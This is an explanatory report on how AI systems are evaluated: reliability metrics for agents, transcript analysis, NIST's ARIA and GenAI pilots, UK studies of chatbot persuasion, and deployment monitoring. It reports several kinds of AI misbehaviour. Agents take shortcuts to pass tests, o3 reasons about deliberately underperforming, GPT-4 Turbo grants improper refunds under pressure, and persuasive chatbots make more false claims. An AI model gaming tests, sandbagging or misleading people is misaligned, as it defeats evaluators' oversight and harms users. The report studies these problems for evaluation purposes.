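| | Starter Kit | TEVV-Athlon draft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Five common risks | The organization's own objectives |
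| Systems covered | Applications built on LLMs | Many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents |
| Measures | Specific ones, such as grounding and retrieval recall | Chosen by the organization |
| Pass mark | Chosen by the organization, with advice on how | No standard list of tests to pass |

A small shop would find the Starter Kit easier to use, since the shop can follow its steps for a question-answering chatbot almost as written. TEVV-Athlon suits a hospital that combines an image classifier with a system that writes reports, because no ready-made list of tests fits both. But TEVV-Athlon takes more skill to use, and two hospitals that follow it correctly could get results that aren't comparable.

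According to Marks, the NIST draft warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it their target. The shop could run into this problem with the Starter Kit. IMDA advises companies to repeat the same tests after major changes to check that nothing has got worse. But if the shop has corrected the chatbot on each question it failed, the chatbot will score too highly on the repeated test, just as it would if the shop had tuned prompts on the final questions.

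Marks also reports that NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use, instead of relying on benchmarks alone. He advises managers to ask what the evaluation left untested. NIST's comment period closed on 6 October 2026. In its notice, NIST asked in particular whether the framework is flexible enough for different systems.

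## Repeated runs, reworded requests and the reading of transcripts

A refund chatbot that gets the same questions wrong every time is easier to manage than one that fails at random, and the difference matters more once the chatbot issues refunds itself.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

Suppose two refund agents each complete 70 out of 100 test requests. Agent A always fails the same 30, which all involve gift cards. Agent B has a 30% chance of failing each request.

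| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed in one run | 70 | 70 on average |
| Requests completed in all of five runs | 70 | 17 on average |
| Requests completed in at least one of five runs | 70 | Nearly 100 |

If the owner uses A, she needs to send only the gift-card requests to her staff. But B would be more useful if an employee checked each result and could ask the agent to try again, since a few attempts would almost always produce a correct one.

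Real agents fail both randomly and consistently, according to *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, an article by Toloka, which supplies data to AI developers. Toloka found that a new model version or a higher reasoning setting fixed the random failures, but 93% to 99% of consistently failed tasks still failed after an upgrade. In about 74% of the tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, every failing run got the same field wrong in the same way. An owner who upgrades should therefore keep her list of blocked requests, and she can add a check for the field that tends to go wrong. Toloka benefits if customers believe that better models alone aren't enough, so these figures need independent confirmation.

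### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve metrics for such differences, grouped under four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

| Dimension | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Run each task five times |
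| Robustness | Faults, changed environment, reworded requests | Make tools fail, change data formats, rephrase the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Have an LLM judge read the record of each task |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. Agent A scores 1, because each p is either 0 or 1. Agent B scores 0.4², or 0.16. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Estimating p from five runs makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is, because some tasks will get nearly the same result every time by chance. B's expected score from five runs is about 0.33, about twice its true value.

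Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. To test reworded requests, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A refund agent that completes 70 requests as originally written and 56 after rewording scores 0.8. An agent that completes 40 with either wording scores 1, although it helps fewer customers in both cases.

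To assess safety, the judge looks for violations such as a wrong refund amount or a skipped identity check. The researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtract the result from 1. Part of their severity scale is questionable. The judge's instructions rate the exposure of personal data as high severity (6 to 8 out of 10), but the scoring then converts these ratings to "medium", which counts half as much as "high".

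The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes such harm in the other 1%.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the tasks it completes with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then sort the tasks into bands of similar confidence. The metric is

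calibration = 1 − sum over all bands of (tasks in band / all tasks) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Suppose a refund agent handles 100 requests and completes 70 correctly:

| Stated confidence | Requests | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 points |

The weighted average gap is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13.5 points, so the agent's calibration is 0.865. It is overconfident in every band. If the owner lets it issue refunds unchecked whenever it is 95% sure, one in five of those refunds will be wrong.

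An agent that is right 70% of the time and always gives its confidence as 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help the owner decide which refunds to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The agent that always gives 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the agent in the table scores about 0.65. If the owner sends the table's 20 least confident cases to her staff, the agent's accuracy on the rest is 76%, compared with 70% overall.

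The Brier score combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence, as a fraction, and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Both agents score 0.79. The overall reliability score uses only the Brier score for predictability, so the two agents would count as equally predictable, although the owner would use them differently.

### What the Princeton researchers found

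The published study covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, up from 14 in the draft that the researchers cited to CAISI. The researchers tested them on GAIA and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. In the τ-bench tasks, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes records in a database, and must follow the airline's policy. Overall reliability again lagged behind accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

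Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents usually took the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some became less accurate when only the wording of the request changed. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

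Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had completed, and the models were severely overconfident. A shop therefore can't yet rely on an AI refund agent to flag its own mistakes.

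These results come from only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks counts for almost four percentage points, so modest differences between models are hard to detect. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be at ordinary settings. Outside readers found a mistake in how an early draft calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that draft may be wrong. The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. The study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, also covers 15 agents.

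One objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Their reply is weaker for narrow tasks such as refunds, where an agent may be so nearly perfect that it is also consistent.

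The metrics also don't give the probability that an agent will work without failure for a stated period, which is how engineers define reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this probability for agents in general. Researchers don't agree on what counts as a failure, nobody can list the requests an agent will meet, and the software and data around it keep changing. A refund agent is an easier case, because the owner can define a wrong refund and knows roughly what customers ask.

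### Whether reliability belongs in the US guidance

In March 2026 the researchers commented on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks. The draft says that many of its practices also apply to properties other than capability, such as robustness, but it treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

In their comment, Princeton University researchers asked CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also wanted evaluators to reword prompts, introduce faults on purpose, ask models how confident they are, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They said evaluators should also state whether a person will check the system's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for software that acts alone.

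There are good reasons for the draft's narrower scope. Five ordinary runs and five reworded ones cost at least ten times as much as a single run, before any tests with faults or changed data formats. The metrics are also new. The researchers corrected one within months, and they describe their scheme as one of many possible schemes. When NIST released the draft, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. Official guidance could entrench weak metrics if it adopted them too early. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science made a similar choice, leaving agent reliability out of its guide and referring readers to Rabanser and colleagues.

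CAISI could ask evaluators to publish the result of every run on every question, which is simpler than reporting twelve metrics. Readers could then calculate consistency with whichever formula they prefer. Extra runs take little compute when answers are short.

### Finding faults in a test by reading transcripts

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but testers have to read the transcripts to learn why, and sometimes the test is at fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, found that agents often failed tasks because their answers broke an explicit instruction, such as one about format. In other cases, the benchmark and the software around the model gave the agent conflicting instructions.

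Scoring programs cause similar errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organizations. On one benchmark, a scoring bug led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On another, too narrow a range of accepted answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5. Faults can also raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that an agent in τ-bench's official code had real test items among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed this only after evaluating the agent, and removed the agent from their analysis.

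Kirgis and colleagues also checked all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks, using transcripts from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents almost always failed, and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. LLM judges assessed whether the agent should have passed, using the instructions, the transcript and the reference answer, but not the recorded result. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

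On average, agents passed 20.8% of the 50 tasks in all five runs, and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones. These figures imply that they passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five runs. The 40.0% may be too high, because the search for faults began with tasks that agents failed, which made it better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The number of faulty tasks is credible, however, since another group had already found errors in 24 of the 50.

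Wrong answer keys also distort calibration scores, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 tasks that had passed the other group's check, and almost every agent had higher predictability scores on these than on the full set.

The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same five-run score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

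### Reading thousands of transcripts

People can't read every transcript of a large test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* is a case study that checked 6,390 transcripts for problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. Many of the institute's transcripts run to dozens of printed pages. Testers therefore use scanners, which are programs or LLMs that search transcripts for a particular pattern.

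Staff from UK AISI, CAISI and several research organizations wrote a joint guide to analyzing transcripts, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It advises testers to decide what they want to find out, organize the transcripts, and read some by hand before building anything. Transcripts worth reading include failures on tasks the model should have managed and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Testers then narrow the question to signs that a scanner can detect, build the scanner, and check it against human labels before using its results.

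In one example, a model did unexpectedly badly on the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench. Some transcripts showed that the agent had declined steps as too dangerous or given up halfway, and the benchmark had counted these as ordinary failures. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then had an LLM scanner sort the transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to complete refusal, and its labels matched the human labels 99% of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because only one researcher did the human labelling and the team used the same transcripts to refine the scanner's definitions. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a scanner on transcripts that were not used to develop it.

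Scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them quote the passage. They also advise testers to check a sample of transcripts in which the scanner found nothing, to estimate how much it missed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) extends the method to other faults, including access to the answers, tool failures, guessing and problems with answer format.

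One possible objection to LLM scanners is that they are also unreliable graders. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than additional runs. This is convincing for clear signs, such as a missing tool, but less convincing for subtle ones. The open questions listed by Dubois and colleagues include how well scanners perform on long transcripts and how many human labels a check needs.

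### Shortcuts

An agent can also pass a task without doing what the tester intended. Hamin and Edelman, two CAISI researchers, define cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it, whether or not the model intended to cheat. They describe two kinds of cheating: finding a solution the agent was not supposed to have, perhaps online, and satisfying the scoring program without achieving the goal.

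In late 2025 CAISI reported on a search of its past transcripts with an LLM-based tool. People confirmed each successful case. Models succeeded by taking shortcuts in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks, depending on the kind of shortcut, and in 4.8% of runs on an internal set of software security tasks. At the 4.8% rate, a reported success rate of 30% would really be about 25%. These are minimum figures, because the tool can miss cases. Models attempted shortcuts much more often than they succeeded with them.

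Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting a shortcut as a success, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice. Some people would count it, since the agent did get the required result. But if a refund agent passes because it found the tester's answer key, which it won't have in real use, its score doesn't predict how it will treat customers.

To prevent shortcuts, CAISI recommends closing loopholes, restricting internet access where a task doesn't need it, and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. If the rules are vague, the score partly measures how strictly each model interprets them. CAISI also found that its review tool worked better when given the intended solution for comparison. Publishing transcripts lets outsiders look for shortcuts but can leak the answers, so CAISI suggests evaluators could release only a representative part.

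### Signs that a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may answer more carefully than it would for a customer, which would inflate its score. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching transcripts for words such as "test", "scenario" or "roleplay", and for remarks about the purpose of an evaluation. A simple word search would also flag a customer asking how to test headphones, so their sample scanner uses an LLM. The scanner records whether the model's suspicion of being tested appears only in its reasoning, and which detail prompted it.

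Test software can give a model a clue that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later.

Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrong because doing too well would bring a penalty. In another case, the model considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Evaluators can tell this apart from an ordinary correct answer only by reading the transcript.

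Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing how often these signs appear in tests and in real use. A tester could also ask the same questions with and without the clue and compare the scores. A count of such remarks is only a minimum, because models don't always write down that they have noticed a test.

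## Studies with human readers and users

A transcript records what a chatbot wrote, but not how readers interpreted it. Suppose 10% of the replies from a shop's chatbot give the wrong refund deadline. If half of the customers who get a wrong reply notice, perhaps because the receipt shows a different date, the chatbot misleads 5% of customers. If a fifth of the customers who get the right deadline don't believe it, another 18% leave without an answer they trust. An accuracy score shows neither figure, so testers need human participants to measure them. Both NIST and UK AISI have run such studies.

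### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST runs ARIA to observe what happens when people use AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organizations submitted seven applications. Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that fitted the user's diet, and in Pathfinder it had to help plan a trip. Only Pathfinder is directly about factual accuracy. NIST used it as a stand-in for cases in which a model confidently makes false statements.

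NIST tested the applications at three levels:

| Level | Who wrote the messages | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | NIST, which used a fixed script of three to eight messages per scenario | Check basic abilities |
| Red teaming | People trying to make the application fail | Find out whether it keeps to its rules under pressure |
| Field testing | People with an ordinary goal, such as planning a meal | See how it performs in realistic use |

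In the Pathfinder scenario, a red teamer might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu, while a field tester planned a trip of her own and stopped when she felt she had the information she needed. An application broke its rules if it gave out prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it couldn't pass by refusing to answer.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled for the red teaming, which was open to any adult living in the United States. The published scores are based on fewer people. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three of the applications, one per scenario, using questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with expert judgements of 196 conversations.

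From this material NIST calculates a Contextual Robustness Index, which is meant to show how well an application keeps up its performance across real situations and users' expectations. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert every answer from an expert or a tester to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk.
2. Average the answers to each question, then average the questions to get one score from the experts and one from the testers. (For field testing, NIST uses medians in some places.)
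3. Average the experts' and testers' scores at each testing level. Model testing has only an experts' score.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

In field testing of the TV application, for example, the experts' score was 3.58 and the users' score 5.00, which gives 4.29. The appendices to the pilot report by NIST (2025) contain these results:

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
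|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task. The overall scores are also hard to compare because the last step of the calculation draws each one from a different kind of test. Pathfinder's comes from people who were trying to break it, the TV application's from ordinary users, and the meal planner's from a script of eight messages. The meal planner looks by far the riskiest, but its users had few complaints.

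Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for that gap. The users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, the application may handle single scripted messages badly, or the script may not resemble what people ask. Some of the scripted messages begin with "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which would confuse any chatbot if sent on their own. But when experts judged the field testers' own conversations, the experts' score was still higher than the users' (3.56 against 2.03). This fits the explanation that users missed faults, but doesn't prove it, because the experts and users answered different questions.

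Users' ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. After each task, field testers rated the information from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate). If NIST converted this scale evenly, users gave the meal planner about 5.8. They rated it before cooking the meal, just as a customer told she had 21 days to get a refund would rate the reply accurate until the shop refused her. Experts also found it hard to judge whether an application had broken its rules. Before calibration, they gave 741 answers to this question, and 111 were "unable to determine". Of all 741, 25% were "yes", compared with 18% in the smaller set that NIST lists as calibrated.

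The main strength of field testing is that people bring their own questions. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper calling for more evaluation in real settings, notes that contamination is less likely when thousands of testers write prompts that no developer could anticipate. The pilot had 19 field testers for these applications, so it demonstrated a method but didn't measure an error rate. NIST has not yet built uncertainty into the index and does not use it to rank models. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme isn't designed for oversight or certification. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organizations that want to run such evaluations themselves.

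### Telling machine summaries from human ones

NIST's GenAI programme began by testing whether anyone could tell that a machine wrote a text. In the pilot, launched in April 2024, some teams built generators that summarized sets of articles on a given topic, and others built detectors that scored each summary from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by AI). *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results using two main measures.

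AUC, the area under the curve, is the same quantity as the discrimination measure for agents' confidence. Here it measures how well a detector's scores separate AI summaries from human ones, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The Brier score is again based on the average squared error, but NIST doesn't subtract it from 1, so lower is better. NIST calculates it separately for AI summaries and human ones. The two measures can disagree, as four imaginary detectors show:

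| Score for every AI summary | Score for every human summary | AUC | Brier score, AI summaries | Brier score, human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.0025 |

The last detector ranks every summary correctly, but a teacher using a cut-off of 0.5 would conclude that people wrote them all.

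One detector in the first round behaved much like the third row, giving scores at or near zero to both people's summaries and those that NIST had produced with GPT-3.5. In the second and third rounds, the best detectors had an AUC close to 1 and Brier scores close to 0 against some generators. Other pairings of detector and generator had an AUC of 0.5 or less and a Brier score of at least 0.99 on the AI summaries, which means that the detector was almost certain a person had written them. A few generators could fool most detectors, though a few detectors could catch almost all generators.

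Iyer and colleagues also found that detectors improved over the three rounds. Eleven outside teams took part in the first round, eight in the second and six in the third, so some of the improvement may come from weaker teams dropping out.

The pilot assumed that each summary was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, which leaves out the common case of a person editing a machine's draft. Neither measure shows whether a summary is correct, because both people and machines can write inaccurate summaries.

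### How many readers would believe it

The evaluation plan for the programme's 2026 text challenge (NIST, 2026) keeps the generators and detectors and adds prompters, who write instructions for the generators. For each topic, a prompter must write one set of prompts that lead to accurate text and another that lead to false or misleading text that the public would find credible. The detectors then estimate whether AI wrote each passage and rate its believability, the proportion of the general public that would believe its main message.

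A false passage can be more believable than an accurate one. For example, 60% of readers might believe a passage that correctly says patients should take an antibiotic for seven days, while 80% believe one that wrongly says they can stop when they feel better. NIST deliberately separates believability from accuracy. Detectors receive no reference text, and the score reflects how convincing a passage seems to an unassisted reader, not whether it can be verified.

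Testing readers on both accurate and misleading passages makes the results easier to interpret. If NIST tested only misleading passages and 30% of readers believed them, the readers might be good at spotting falsehoods, or they might distrust everything. If 80% believed the accurate passages, they could tell the difference, but if only 32% did, they barely could. NIST also collects misleading text to train detectors to recognize it, according to its *GenAI* page.

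The measure still has problems. NIST defines believability as a share of the public but illustrates it with a scale of one person's belief, from "I strongly disbelieve it" to "I strongly believe it". A score of 0.7 could therefore mean that 70% of readers are convinced or that every reader is leaning towards belief. Under the plan, a detector also succeeds if it gives low believability scores to inaccurate text. But if 80% of the public would believe a false passage, the correct prediction is 0.8, and a detector that predicts 0.2 because it detected the error is measuring accuracy instead of believability. The challenge page's criterion, that scores should correlate with how many people believe the text, is better.

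NIST first planned to finish both phases of the challenge by the end of October 2026. It later moved the trial run to September and October and listed the dates of both phases as to be decided. It appears not to have published results from either phase. When it does, the results will show how convincing AI text can be when someone writes prompts for that purpose, but not how often an ordinary chatbot misinforms people who ask it ordinary questions.

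### Chatbots compared with internet search

UK AISI has studied that situation more directly, with voters looking up political facts. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 people just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot before the election for information relevant to their choice. Of those who had used one for political information, 87% considered it accurate, but, as with ARIA's field testers, this measures trust rather than accuracy.

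The researchers then ran a trial with 1,147 people and randomly assigned each to use a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics with the assigned tool and rated all the statements again, so the other two topics served as a comparison.

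Doing research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. In the statistical model, the gap between the two widened by 0.26, or roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

The interval is fairly wide relative to the effect, and is consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two were equivalent because the interval "fully encloses" the range of differences they had defined in advance as negligible. Equivalence normally requires the reverse, that the interval lie inside that range. Unless the wording is a mistake, the trial rules out a large difference but leaves a modest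 one possible.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned compared with ordinary GPT-4o (estimated difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

This design measures whether voters end up believing more true things and fewer false ones, which is the outcome that matters most to them. Errors they notice and ignore don't affect the result. But the design doesn't measure the accuracy of the chatbots' answers. The trial covered only statements the researchers chose, so it would miss facts a chatbot invented about anything else. An average can also hide a small group of users who came away misinformed.

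Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one country, one election, four subjects and short sessions. Their chatbots mostly lacked the web search that newer ones have, and many search engines now put AI summaries at the top of the page, so chatbots and search engines have become more alike. They defend the trial as a baseline, since there is very little field data on how chatbots affect people's beliefs. UK AISI adds that the pattern could change with each new model.

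### Chatbots that try to persuade

Researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and other universities have also run a much larger study, in which chatbots tried to change people's political opinions. The first version, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, July 2025), reports on three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Science* published the paper that December, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

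Each participant rated their agreement with statements on one issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the chatbot which position to argue for and assigned it one of eight strategies at random. They measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference averaged 9.4 points across conditions.

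The most effective strategy was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model about the user's characteristics added less than half a point. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

The claims themselves were mostly accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the strategy that persuaded best also produced more false claims in the strongest models. When told to focus on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Changes to the models' training had mixed effects:

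| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive of several replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the chatbots moved opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the chatbots averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. A participant therefore read roughly seven inaccurate claims in a conversation with the most persuasive settings and about one in an average conversation.

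The extra false claims were probably not what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims helped once they took the total number of claims into account. They also told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The last row of the table is better evidence that persuasiveness and the rate of false claims can change independently, since that training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

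### How the persuasion study checked its claims

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, too many for people to check by hand. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100 and gave a short reason. To validate this method, two professional fact-checkers counted and rated the claims in 198 messages. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's, and their claim counts had a correlation of 0.87.

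These correlations are high, but a correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It would still be 1 if the model had rated every message exactly 15 points too low. The researchers also chose the 198 messages to cover the full range of accuracy evenly. Such a sample contains more clear cases than a random one, which tends to raise the correlation.

A more serious limitation is that all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whereas the main findings compare different models and strategies. Fiedler's biology test showed that the same LLM judge can be much worse at grading one model than another. Suppose two chatbots both make accurate claims 90% of the time, but one cites well-known facts and the other obscure ones. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the well-known facts and 20% of the obscure ones, and accepts 10% of false claims from either,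 the chatbots score 86.5% and 73%. The checker's errors alone would create this 13.5-point gap, which is about as large as several in the study. Such errors could affect the study's comparisons because a chatbot told to pack in facts may well include more obscure ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues address part of this concern. Their results were essentially the same when they used the average rating instead of counting claims above 50, so the cut-off doesn't explain them. To address the rest, they would need fact-checkers to rate samples from each model and strategy they compare. They could then correct each score separately, using the methods testers apply to other LLM judges.

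Another objection is that the participants were paid and may have had more patience for a political argument than most people. The researchers agree that this could limit the effect in practice, and cite preliminary work suggesting that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are hard to sustain outside a survey. But they point out that participants averaged seven exchanges when they needed only two to be paid, and that over a third of the effect of GPT-4o conversations remained after a month. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and counting them as unpersuaded didn't change the main results.

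The 19% share of inaccurate claims isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because every chatbot in the experiment was set up to win an argument. A person who asks a neutral question will usually get fewer claims and no deliberate slant. The study is better evidence of how a company's choices can affect accuracy. For example, a shop that trains its chatbot to talk customers out of refunds should check whether the replies have become less accurate as well as more convincing.

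Neither of the two British studies asked participants whether they believed a particular false claim the chatbot had just made. Luettgau and colleagues measured belief in true and false statements but did not count the false claims in the conversations, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted false claims but measured opinions on policy. Researchers could fill this gap by fact-checking each conversation soon after it ended, then asking the participant about a few of its true and false claims, mixed with similar claims she had not read. They would also have an ethical duty to correct any false claims before she left.

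## Evidence from systems in use

The British researchers chose the topics for their experiments and gave each chatbot its instructions. After release, people ask a chatbot whatever they like, so its error rate may differ from any figure measured beforehand. No national institute appears to have published an error rate measured after release. CAISI has studied why this rate is hard to obtain, and the best figures come from broadcasters, lawyers and the UK government's digital service.

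### Why monitoring is difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of people who monitor AI systems or would like to. CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a wider group of developers, testing firms and academics. The paper gives the total as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme. The findings show which problems practitioners complain about, but not how common each problem is.

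The main obstacle to testing accuracy after release is the lack of correct answers to compare with. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but nobody has written one for the questions customers ask. Correct answers often cost a lot, arrive late or never arrive. If the shop's chatbot tells a customer she has 21 days to return an item instead of 14, the shop learns of the error when she comes in too late. But a customer who is told he has only seven days may give up on day eight, and the shop never hears about it.

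Workshop participants expected users to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. They also had no agreed baselines for performance, or agreed thresholds for how far it can fall before someone should investigate. Reading users' conversations can invade their privacy, and employing people to check answers is expensive.

The developer of a language model may also not know how people use it unless the company that built the application monitors its use and shares what it finds. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent such monitoring or sharing, and companies have little incentive to publicize their failures.

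Rao and colleagues mainly document these problems rather than prescribe solutions. They report repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods, such as field studies and incident reporting. Their open questions include who should monitor systems, how often, and which measures from pre-release tests still work after release.

For a small application like the shop's chatbot, staff can grade a random sample of 200 replies each month against the shop's current rules. If 5% are wrong, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points. Unlike complaints, a random sample includes replies to customers who gave up. An institute can't do the same for a general assistant because it has neither the replies nor a complete set of correct answers.

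### Who has usage data and incident reports

Companies that run AI systems mostly keep their usage data, the record of what people ask and what the system replies, to themselves. Some publish summaries. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, finds patterns in users' conversations, but its designers warn that the patterns may not hold for other companies' systems.

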